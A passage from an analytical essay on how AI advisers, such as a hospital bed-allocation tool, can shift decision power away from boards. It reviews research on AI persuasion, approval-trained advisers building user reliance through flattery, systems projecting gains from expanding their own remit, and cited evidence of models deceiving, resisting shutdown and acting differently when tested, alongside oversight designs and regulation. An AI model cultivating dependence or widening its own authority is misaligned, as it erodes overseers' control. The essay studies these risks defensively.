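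Thorstad's objections are strong against treating the theorems as a forecast. Turner and colleagues made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking could become plausible. The objections are much weaker against using POWER to describe an agent's position. For example, an AI tool that manages beds for ten hospitals can do more than one that manages beds for two, whatever its goal.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the claim that they will. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one option offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. But many pairs of options can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In position 1, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other two equally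 likely. In position 2, it can raise any one to a probability of 3/5, leaving the other two at 1/5 each. Neither position can be ranked above the other, because each allows probabilities that the other doesn't.

| Agent's goal | Chance of success in position 1 | Chance of success in position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one bad outcome | 1 | 4/5 |
| Get one good outcome | 1/2 | 3/5 |

Neither position is more useful for both agents, so predicting which one an agent will choose requires knowing something about its goals. Tarsney concludes that the tendency to seek power predicts behaviour best when near-absolute power is within reach, and may predict little in a world of many competing agents.

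He also points out that gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from someone. In a group of friends who would accept anyone's choice of pizza toppings, each has absolute power over the pizza. A board that would accept any projection gives its adviser the same kind of power, even if the adviser does nothing to get it. The board keeps its own power as long as it could still refuse. Which of them gives way matters only when they want different things.

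### Are persuasive projections a form of power?

The argument that they are has three premises:

1. Whoever shapes people's beliefs about the results of a choice controls part of the choice.
2. The people choosing cannot check counterfactual projections.
3. Control that someone can use at their own discretion is power, even if nobody intends it to be.

The first premise establishes only that an adviser has influence. All good advice changes decisions, so influence alone is not a reason to monitor an adviser. Influence becomes power when nobody adequately checks the advice, because the adviser can then vary it a lot and still be believed. A doctor who finds a fracture changes what the patient does next, but has little choice about what to report, because another doctor can read the same X-ray. The hospital's vendor could project that waits will fall by 4, 12 or 20 percent, and the board might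 believe any of these figures.

The second premise is too strong. Trials, ranges of estimates and tests of other assumptions can't show exactly what would have happened under the other choice, but they limit how far an adviser can mislead people.

Rival projections might limit it further. If the ward managers commission their own analysis and it projects that waits would fall by 10 percent under their management, the board has good reason to distrust both reports. This works best when the two sides have similar resources and independent methods, but it does little about assumptions they share. For example, if both sides argue over who would shorten the average wait, neither questions whether the average wait is the right measure of success.

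The third premise raises the question of whether a system without goals can hold power. Max Weber, quoted in Who Rules America?'s *Studying power*, defined power as people's chance to "realize their own will" even against resistance. Software with no will can't have power in that sense. Dahl's measure doesn't require intention, but he confined it to relations among people. POWER averages over goals that an observer imagines for the agent, so it can't show that the agent has goals of its own. On these definitions, a system without goals can have a great deal of influence but no power, like a mountain range that determines where traders travel.

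The objection has a limit, because people can adjust software much more easily than they can move mountains. The power may therefore belong to the people who shaped the projection and its presentation. That is usually the right description, and it makes the argument more precise without defeating it, since someone still has discretion over what the board believes. Several people may share that discretion, as when a developer fixes how the model reasons, a vendor sets the baseline for comparison, and an operations manager chooses which figures to put on the board's slides. Dahl's company shows why it is worth tracing a proposal back to whoever could have changed it.

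A model's error may sometimes affect a board's decision without anyone exercising power. If no one foresaw the error or could have steered it, no one used it to get their way. It is still a problem that the decision depended on something no one examined.

The argument therefore holds when someone can vary the projection at will, the board has no good way of noticing, and the projection is hard to refuse, but it doesn't hold for every persuasive projection.

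### An AI that out-persuaded experts

Having discretion over a projection is of little use if the projection doesn't persuade its audience. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems persuade people in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Half the conversations lasted at least 14 minutes. Participants weren't told whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

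| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

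Everyone except the ordinary workers could win a prize of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research. Their coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap, but the debaters' own results improved too little to rule out chance.

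The AI's advantage seems to have come from the volume of text it produced. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the restriction, and persuaders who made more claims changed more minds.

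Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. When more of a partner's claims were false, people were barely more likely to feel that the partner had made things up. This is good support for a weaker version of the second premise. People could in principle have checked the claims, but in a fast conversation they mostly couldn't tell which ones were wrong.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and the AI increased them by about 21 pence.

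Most of the effect on opinions wore off. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first.

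The fading of persuasive effects is less reassuring for institutions than for voters. A hospital board that hears a persuasive case in the afternoon may vote that evening to sign a three-year contract, which will still bind the hospital after the directors' enthusiasm has gone.

Even so, the study is only indirect evidence about projections that go to committees. The participants were alone, had nothing at stake in the policy discussions and didn't have to defend their opinions to anyone. Directors can argue with each other, ask their staff and put off a decision until another meeting, and they may have to answer for the result. The researchers also instructed the AI to persuade, and a tool that projects waiting times may not have been given that instruction.

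The AI's advantage might also shrink or disappear in written reports, because the human persuaders had to compose their messages live and could not paste in prepared text. A consultant with three weeks to write a board paper can fill it with as many claims as any AI. The gap could reappear if directors questioned the system during the meeting and it answered each doubt with another page of figures.

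Hackenburg and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that rival projections will cancel each other out. If only some people can afford the most persuasive systems, those people gain an advantage. If everyone has them, the companies that supply them could still influence a dispute by deciding which positions their models can be used to argue for. The hospital's managers and the vendor might each hire an AI analyst without knowing that both depend on the same developer.

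### Five hard cases

The following cases separate influence from power more sharply than the definitions do. The same five criteria apply to each.

| Case | Is it accurate? | Can people check it? | Who has discretion? | Is it easy to refuse? | Does the adviser's remit grow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weather service that everyone obeys | Yes | Within days | Forecasters, a little | Yes | No |
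| A spreadsheet | As accurate as its inputs and formulas | Yes, if they open it | Whoever built it | Yes | No |
| True projections, selectively shown | Each one is | Only the ones they see | Whoever selects them | Hard without the missing ones | Not necessarily |
| A vendor who tunes the baseline | The tool's own figure may be | If they hold the old records | The vendor | Depends on the board's own analysts | Yes, if it wins the contract |
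| A system that projects gains from widening its own remit | Possibly | Less after each expansion | Its operators, and perhaps the system | Harder after each expansion | Yes |

Even universal obedience is poor evidence of power when people obey because the adviser keeps being right. The weather service, for example, has enormous influence but very little power. If its forecasters invented a storm to empty the beaches, people would see the next day that there was no storm, and after a few such forecasts they would stop listening. Forecasters do have some discretion over warnings, since a 30 percent chance of flooding might or might not justify one.

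The person who builds a spreadsheet may have power over the decisions made with it. If only one employee in a finance department understands the spreadsheet, that employee can decide a budget by changing a growth rate. An AI tool that lets directors enter their own assumptions and see how the results change is more like a shared spreadsheet than an adviser, though less so if nobody can follow how it gets from the assumptions to the answer.

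An analyst can exercise power over a decision without saying anything false, by choosing which true findings to report. Suppose an analyst projects the tool's effect on twenty wards and finds shorter waits on eight and longer waits on twelve. A report on only the eight would contain accurate projections but mislead any board that didn't know about the other twelve. If the analyst chose the eight to win the vote, this is also manipulation. An analyst who left out the twelve to save space hasn't manipulated anyone, but the board is just as badly informed.

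The vendor who chooses the baseline can decide whether the tool's 4.4-hour wait counts as a 12 percent improvement or a 4 percent one. Both comparisons may be defensible, so the vendor can easily pick the one that suits it and is hard to fault for doing so. By Pettit's standard, the vendor has this power even if it picks the fairest baseline, as long as the board couldn't have told that baseline from a less fair one. The board can remove most of this power by setting the baseline before the vendor runs the numbers.

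The system that projects gains from widening its own remit is the most troubling, even if every projection is true. Suppose it runs the beds in two of the group's ten hospitals, so the board can compare those two with the other eight. The board approves an expansion to five, then to eight, then to all ten, each time because the system projects an improvement. Each expansion leaves fewer hospitals for comparison and fewer managers who could take the work back, which makes the next projection harder to check and harder to refuse. Once the system runs all ten, the board has no hospital left for comparison. The system also has more POWER in Turner and colleagues' sense, because it controls more beds and can do more with them.

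None of this shows that the system wants anything. If a board asks whether the tool should run more hospitals, an honest projection may favour the tool. It would be more suspicious if the system repeatedly offered such projections unasked, but that could still reflect the vendor's sales plan. Whether the system itself might come to favour such projections depends on how its developers train it and what they reward.

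## Whether an adviser would come to seek influence

An AI adviser could gain influence because its users fall into the habit of following it, because its training rewards messages that make people depend on it, or because it has a goal that influence would help it achieve. A hospital board might not be able to tell which was happening, because in each case the board would ask its bed-projection tool for more projections and question fewer of them. But the causes need different remedies. Retraining the tool would do little to change the directors' habits, and good habits may not last if training rewards the tool for weakening them.

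People can form a habit of relying on an adviser just because it is usually right. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) describes a driver who asks an AI assistant for directions, stops checking them because they are usually correct, and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone. The driver's goals haven't changed, and this can happen without the assistant trying to gain anything. The habit doesn't always form, as Kentucky's bail judges showed.

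### Training that rewards changing the audience

Suppose the developers of a news app judge its recommendation system by how well it predicts what readers will click. The system can score better by learning what readers like, or by making them more predictable, for instance by driving away those with unusual tastes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a system will exploit its power to change its own future data. The researchers call this incentive hidden if training does not lead the system to act on it.

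In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a program had to predict two random numbers that averaged zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But if the program predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became easier to predict in the next round, so a mistake now reduced errors later. Programs trained in the ordinary way, to reduce the current error, almost never exploited this. When an outer loop trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best, programs in large groups often learned to make the mistake, although the measure of success had not changed.

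A vendor does something similar if it compares versions of a product in use and keeps the ones with the best results. If it kept the version whose projections came true most often, it could unintentionally select for self-confirming projections.

Krueger and colleagues also tried to prevent this behaviour by rotating the programs among separate environments, so that no program benefited from its own earlier effects. This nearly eliminated the behaviour in the simple tests but did not work in a simulated news service, where the outer loop had made readers' interests change faster and further. The researchers had assumed in the simulation that recommendations change interests, so their experiments show that some training methods find opportunities to benefit from such changes, but not how often those opportunities arise with real audiences.

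The evidence that AI systems hold goals of their own is harder to connect with advice. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) cite mounting evidence of systems that deceive people, resist shutdown, or change their behaviour when they detect a test. They suspect that systems pick up such drives by imitating human writing, and that training on human approval makes the problem worse. This is reason enough to take seriously the possibility that an adviser would seek influence, but it doesn't show that any adviser has encouraged an institution to rely on it in order to pursue a goal. An adviser without goals could also encourage reliance if its training rewarded it for doing so.

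### What users approve of

The best data on how people come to defer to AI systems come from consumers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest, from none to severe, for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, leave moral judgements to the AI, or hand over decisions that depend on the user's own values. More than 95 percent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

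Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases, at least one of the risks appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software. They also looked for actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users had apparently adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018 percent they had acted against their own values, such as by sending an AI-drafted message they later regretted. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking advice may never return to say so.

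Users mostly asked for this kind of help. They requested word-for-word messages to send to partners and relatives, accepted them as written, and came back for more. Some of the most dependent users asked whether to shower or eat first. Habit and user demand explain these conversations at least as well as an adviser seeking influence would.

Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 other conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, with more worrying results. Conversations with a moderate or severe level of any of the three risks received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Users gave much lower ratings when they had acted against their values, often because they already regretted it. A developer who trained on these ratings would reward some harmful advice, because many users approve before they discover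 a problem, if they ever do.

But developers don't usually train directly on raw ratings. They often train a *preference model*, which predicts which answers people will prefer, and use its scores to train the assistant. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over a user's judgement, and used a preference model to choose among up to 32 answers to each. Selecting answers this way did not make those that took over the user's judgement much more or less common.

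The share of rated conversations that showed these risks rose over the year, but different people may have been giving ratings by the end. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they could not see whether any one person's reliance grew with use.

### An adviser that can only talk

Oberman asks when it would pay an adviser to make reliance grow. His model has one person and one AI adviser, which can send messages but can't act. In each round, the person does what the adviser recommends with probability r, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Each message can change r, which is the person's reliance:

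next round's r = (1 − λ)·r + k·(1 − r).

Here k is how strongly the message builds reliance, and λ is how quickly reliance fades. (These letters replace Oberman's, some of which have other meanings in Aghion and Tirole's model.) The factor 1 − r is how much further reliance can grow. If reliance is 20 percent, k is 0.01 and none of it fades, one message raises reliance to 20.8 percent. An adviser that builds reliance in every round pushes it towards k/(k + λ), which is 50 percent if k and λ are equal.

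Oberman defines the person's power as what they can still guarantee for themselves, whatever the adviser says. Suppose that in each round the person can do a hard task, which they value at 1, or an easy one, which they value at 0. Alone, they always do the hard task. An adviser that always recommends the easy task succeeds with probability r, so the person can guarantee only 1 − r. The guarantee is just as low if the adviser always recommends the hard task, because it could switch to recommending the easy one and the person could not fully resist. Oberman presents this as a way to quantify Pettit's idea of domination.

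The adviser's power is the largest change it can make to the probability of any event, compared with the person's default. In a single round, that change is at most r. Oberman proves that if the adviser can recommend anything the person might have done anyway, more reliance never increases what the person can guarantee or reduces what the adviser can do.

The adviser in the model has no wish for power. It maximises approval, which has two parts. A plain, helpful answer earns the most approval for its content, while a message that builds reliance, perhaps through flattery, is slightly less useful and earns c less. But people who already defer to the adviser question it less and rate it higher, which adds a·r to its approval in every round. Building reliance is therefore an investment. Starting from zero reliance, one such message loses c now and gains a·k in every later round. The adviser's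 patience, γ, is the weight it gives to the next round compared with this one. If nothing fades, the message pays when

a·k·γ / (1 − γ) > c, which means γ > c / (a·k + c).

In Oberman's example, a is 1, c is 0.1 and k is 0.01, so the threshold is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. An adviser with γ = 0.95 is above it. In a relationship with no end, the adviser gives up 0.1 to send one reliance-building message and gains 0.19 from it. The gain is only 0.097 in a session of 15 rounds, so the best policy includes no such messages, but at 16 rounds it reaches 0.102 and the best policy includes them.

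The next table applies the same model to longer sessions.

| Rounds in a session | Reliance-building messages under the best policy | Reliance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 1% |
| 30 | 12 | 11% |
| No limit | 64 | 47% |

The motive therefore appears suddenly at 16 rounds, but its effect is tiny at first. The adviser eventually stops because each message adds less to reliance as reliance grows. A more patient adviser stops later, and reliance approaches 100 percent as γ approaches 1.

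Oberman's argument avoids a weakness of the theorems about power-seeking, which is that they average over goals an agent might have. It assumes only one goal, approval, which developers do train for. But he works out what the best policy would do, and training may not find that policy. Tests by Krueger and colleagues suggest that whether it does depends on the training method.

### What caps and resets can fix

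In Oberman's model, a check at launch can't limit the loss because it measures reliance before the adviser has had time to change it. Checking each message for signs of steering can also miss the problem, since the adviser can build reliance while recommending what the person was already going to do.

A *cap* holds reliance below a fixed level, whatever happens between the person and the adviser. For example, a hospital could let the tool decide at most one bed in five. A cap limits how much of their guarantee people can lose, but it doesn't remove the adviser's motive to build reliance up to the cap or undo earlier harm. Suppose an adviser has a 5 percent chance in each round of persuading a manager to break up the team that allocates beds, and nobody can put the team back together. After 14 rounds, the team is more likely than not to be gone, even though reliance never rose above 5 percent.

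A *reset* returns reliance to its starting level at regular intervals. If the intervals are short enough, 15 rounds or fewer in Oberman's example, building reliance is never worthwhile for the adviser, and the motive disappears. However, a reset doesn't limit influence within a session, which can be large if the person starts out trusting or the adviser builds rapport quickly. It also can't reverse earlier decisions or restore skills lost through disuse.

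A cap blocks good advice along with bad, and a reset erases memory that makes an assistant useful. Resets may also be harder to carry out in practice than they are in the model. Oberman describes a reset as wiping the assistant's memory, which would leave the user's habit in place. To break that habit, a hospital would probably have to run without the tool for a while or bring in staff who had never used it.

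### From one user to a board

The model covers one person with fixed wants, who either complies with the advice or ignores it. It leaves out someone who learns from the advice and makes a different plan, as a driver might infer from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead. It includes no committee or rival advisers, and reliance doesn't depend on the quality of the advice. Oberman chose some of these simplifications to study the worst case.

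The result would carry over to a hospital board only if somebody trained or selected the tool on a signal that rises with the board's reliance, such as directors' ratings or contract renewals, and did so over a period long enough for influence gained early to raise that signal later. A tool trained only on ratings of single answers might never learn to build influence this way. Directors who rely on a tool would also have to rate it more highly. Oberman assumes that they do. Sharma and colleagues' finding on approval is consistent with this assumption, but the study did not compare the same people before and after they became reliant.

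Reliance would also have to last. If it faded by 5 percent a round, perhaps because directors left or colleagues challenged them, the threshold in Oberman's example would rise from 0.909 to 0.952. An adviser with γ = 0.95 would then never build reliance.

A committee could weaken the effect if its members rarely defer to the tool, or strengthen it if they usually do. If each of five directors independently defers 20 percent of the time, a majority defers in about 6 percent of votes. If each defers 80 percent of the time, a majority defers in about 94 percent. Directors who read the same report and discuss it are not independent, so they might defer together more often than this suggests when individual reliance is low. A rival adviser might lead them to defer less.

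Finally, a cap has to come from outside the relationship between the board and its adviser. Oberman points out that the people who enforce an institution's cap are users too. A board that has come to trust its adviser may vote to raise the cap.

### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Some researchers have tried to design advisers that gain nothing from influence. Decision scoring rules are meant to reward honest forecasts even though the forecasts affect the decision. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) instead considers an *oracle*, an AI system that can only answer questions, and makes its reward independent of how anyone reacts to its answer.

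A *counterfactual oracle* is rewarded only for predictions that nobody reads. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automated process later checks it against what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, people read the answer, but only after the oracle has shut down with no reward. The oracle therefore can't gain any reward by influencing readers, and its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the prediction.

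Armstrong and O'Rorke tested this on 26 imaginary companies whose profits depended partly on the published forecast. If a company would earn 10 with no forecast, publishing a forecast of p changes its profit to 7 + 0.6p. The counterfactual oracle learns to answer 10, and the company then earns 13. An adviser rewarded for accuracy after publication would do best to forecast 17.5, because the reactions of investors and customers would then bring the profit to 17.5. As expected, the oracle's error fell to zero when nobody read its answers but not when people did. The design therefore gives up some accuracy to remove the motive to influence people.

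The design also works only if users sometimes go without an answer and there is a reliable way to grade the hidden answers. If the hospital hid the tool's projection one month in twenty, it would have to allocate beds that month without help. It couldn't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might then predict the effect of the second one's answer. The design doesn't supply outcomes for options that nobody tried. Armstrong and O'Rorke note that an oracle learns to predict whether a medical treatment works only if people test the treatment when the oracle's answer is hidden.

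*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers go unread only in the system's model of the world. Users would always get an answer, but they would have to trust that model.

Armstrong and O'Rorke also propose limiting the oracle to a short list of safe answers, such as yes and no, which leaves little room for a manipulative message. But they warn that the worst questions for such an oracle are those where giving an answer makes it come true. A "yes" to whether the tool should manage the beds could shift as much authority as a long report.

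### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues want to prevent the motive from forming during training. They call their proposed system "disinterested" because its training gives it no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about. Oberman contributed to both the warning and this proposal.

The design first labels direct measurements and proven results in the training data as facts, and most other text as claims that somebody made. If a vendor promised shorter waits in a brochure, the data would record that "the vendor claimed that the tool shortens waits", and the system would have to estimate how likely the claim is to be true. The system is meant to explain what people write without imitating their goals. Training then moves it towards the probabilities that follow from its starting assumptions and a fixed set of data. This training does not reward or penalise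 the system for anything that happens after a prediction is released. When people use the system, a guardrail withholds any answer whose release would raise the estimated risk of a specified harm too far.

The central requirement is *consequence-invariance*. If possible futures that the system's starting assumptions treat as equally likely were swapped, but the past stayed the same, the training process should treat the swapped predictions exactly as it treated the originals. A training process that favoured predictions that brought about one of those futures would not meet this requirement.

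Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a point that moves left or right along a line, partly in response to published predictions. A consequence-invariant predictor can't steer the point towards +5 from both sides, because the mirror image of that behaviour would steer it towards −5. The predictor could still steer the point towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

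chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training favours some over others. C is the factor by which training can increase that share. If one predictor in a million were dangerous and training made such predictors 100 times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in 10,000. These numbers are illustrative, as the paper doesn't measure R or C. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training selects for them.

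One objection is that a capable system might learn to make the world easier to predict, as Krueger and colleagues' programs did. The proposed reply is that developers must not use results from after release to update the system or to choose between versions of it. Those results can enter a later training run only as ordinary data. This is a good answer for a single run, provided developers follow the rule.

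Another objection concerns predictions that affect their own outcomes. When several different predictions would each come true if issued, Bengio and colleagues have separate software choose among them using explicit, audited rules. This makes the choice visible, but it gives whoever writes the rules real authority over the outcome.

A third objection is that a system may have learned things that its answers don't reveal. The design requires the system to estimate whether explanations are true, and those explanations are stated in ordinary language that people can inspect. Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves only part of the problem, since some of what a system has learned might never appear in words.

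The paper sets requirements for labelling the data but doesn't provide a finished method, and the link between the formal definition of consequence-invariance and the informal rule against rewarding consequences needs more work. The guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, groups of interacting predictors, or the safety of AI agents that use the predictor. It also depends on starting assumptions and data that nobody has rigged.

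Even a predictor that met every requirement could gain influence through habit, since people may stop checking an adviser that is honest and usually right. Customers could also select for persuasiveness, even if training did not. For example, if hospitals kept renewing contracts for the predictors their boards found most persuasive, persuasive predictors would become more common.

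## What oversight could measure and require

Better training alone can't determine who ends up deciding, so someone may also have to watch the institution. A regulator, an auditor or the board itself could do this, but it isn't obvious that any of them should, or that they would know what to look for.

### Whether to track influence at all

A reviewer who checks projections one at a time can approve each one and still miss their combined effect on who decides. Each expansion of the hospital group's bed tool, for instance, could be reasonable on its own evidence. Competition authorities face the same problem when a company buys one small rival after another, and the 2023 US merger guidelines let US authorities examine the whole series of purchases together. An overseer who kept a running list of changes in who makes each decision could review those changes together in the same way.

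Waiting also makes a shift harder to reverse, as it did at the German bank, and makes evidence about the shift harder to obtain. The patients suing UnitedHealth did not win access to documents about who controlled coverage decisions until more than six years after naviHealth started the work.

Critics can reply that good advice is supposed to change decisions. A measure of influence would rank a weather service highly, for example. Singling out AI would also be hard to justify, because people in Naito and Shirado's study gave up a sure benefit more often when a human expert had made the prediction. If a hospital had to log every AI projection but not consultants' reports, it could avoid the rule by hiring consultants, who might use the same AI.

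This is a very good objection to tracking all influence. It is a much weaker objection to tracking changes in who decides, because most advice, however good, doesn't change who makes the decision.

The burden of oversight also matters, because logging takes staff time and some ways of measuring influence involve withholding useful advice. A careful check is reasonable when a hospital group is about to hand over every bed for three years, but a ward manager who asks a chatbot about next week's rota shouldn't have to fill in a form.

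Existing duties on decision-makers might make new rules unnecessary. British company directors must exercise independent judgement and reasonable care, and English public bodies generally can't delegate discretion that Parliament gave them. A director who signs whatever a tool proposes may already be breaking the law. But Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, or from experts chosen with reasonable care. That protection is sensible because directors can't check everything themselves, but it also makes approving a report legally safer than overruling it. It is unclear how far the protection extends to a report that software wrote.

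These duties also apply to one decision at a time, usually after something has gone wrong and someone has sued. If every decision in a series is defensible, nobody has a claim. The duties are therefore better suited to penalizing a careless decision than to detecting that a board has stopped making decisions.

### What EU law covers

Several of the main EU rules on AI cover part of the problem, but none requires anyone to report or justify a transfer of decision rights.

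Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban protects groups as well as individuals, and it applies whether or not the effect was intended. A vendor that showed a hospital board good results from eight wards and hid bad results from twelve others might break it, if patients were likely to suffer significant harm. The ban does not cover an accurate projection that persuades a board to give up control.

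Another part of the Act deals with over-reliance. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a system's output automatically, and can disregard or reverse that output. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems inside other products, as Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association, explains. (The Omnibus also added prohibitions, which the Slovenian regulator AKOS dates from 2 December 2026, but they concern sexual images.)

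Even then, the duties will apply only to the uses on the Act's high-risk lists. Those uses include credit scoring, recruitment and eligibility for public benefits, so the duties would cover tools like the ones at the German bank and the consumer goods firm. The lists do not include advising a board or a cabinet on strategy.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, comes closer to addressing AI's influence on institutional decision-makers. Developers can voluntarily use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires signatories to assess four risks. One is harmful manipulation, which includes the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among "high-stakes decision-makers", presumably including ministers and hospital directors. But the code covers what a developer's model could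 do to such people, and no developer can see how often a particular board overrules its tool.

The EU's highest court has gone furthest towards treating a projection as a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and SCHUFA argued that the lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court considered real authority rather than formal authority. But the ruling only protects people from decisions based on their personal data, so it would not help ward managers who lost control of the beds.

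### What the AI companies' own rules cover

Google DeepMind's framework for severe risks has the most explicit category for manipulation. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for it, a threshold at which a model could do serious harm without extra precautions. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still lists manipulation under misuse. The category doesn't cover a board that gradually comes to depend on an honest tool, because nobody has misused the tool.

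Google DeepMind tests for influence experimentally by randomly assigning people to a non-AI baseline or to explicit or non-explicit steering by an AI, then measuring how their attitudes and behaviour change. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the capability level "exploratory". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, finds that the framework as a whole still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

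OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), by contrast, tracks three areas of dangerous capability and no longer includes persuasion, which was in the original version. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that the company might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the removal of persuasion the one big change he was "definitely not okay with". Advice to a hospital board is neither campaigning nor misuse, so only the Model Spec could apply to it.

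The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec made human agency one of its five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that allows a model to predict what a user would choose after more thought and to help the user think it through, but forbids it to act as though the user had already chosen. If OpenAI's models follow this, they will be less likely to substitute a projection for a person's decision.

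The passage is about a user, however, and the user of a bed-allocation tool may be an operations manager who wants to exclude the ward managers from decisions. Helping that person choose and act could weaken everyone else's say. OpenAI also concedes that its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes. A month later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits would not solve the hospital's problem, because a tool can take over bed allocation without being superintelligent.

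Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should think and act, puts human oversight first, as Fortune (2026) reported when the company published it in January. It also deals directly with power. Claude should not seek or keep power in unauthorised ways, should be willing to refuse power it ought not to have, and should not influence people by exploiting their weaknesses. Anthropic adds that giving AI systems irrevocable, high-stakes power calls for extreme caution, and that it wants to avoid such decisions for now where possible. (Its separate safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, left persuasion out of its commitments in 2024 because the company thought the capability too poorly understood.)

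The constitution is the only one of these company documents that clearly bears on whether an AI should accept authority that people offer it. How it applies depends largely on what "unauthorised" means. A board that votes to hand over control of the beds has authorised the transfer. But when managers stop reading the suggestions they accept, nobody has authorised a transfer or broken a rule, and the model has no obvious moment to refuse.

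### Can people oversee the systems they rely on?

The AI Act addresses over-reliance by requiring human oversight by someone who knows about the danger and can step in. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) is the best-known argument that this often fails. Green surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some required officials to keep their discretion, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". He found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people mostly can't do what the policies require, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice. Second, the promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty system, then shifts the blame for its errors to the person overseeing it.

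Green would require a public body to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works, before adopting it. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could reject the algorithm.

The Wisconsin bail trial supports only part of this. On some measures the judge did better than the score alone would have, but seeing the recommendation didn't help. Green could fairly say that nobody would have known either fact without a trial, and that he is asking for trials.

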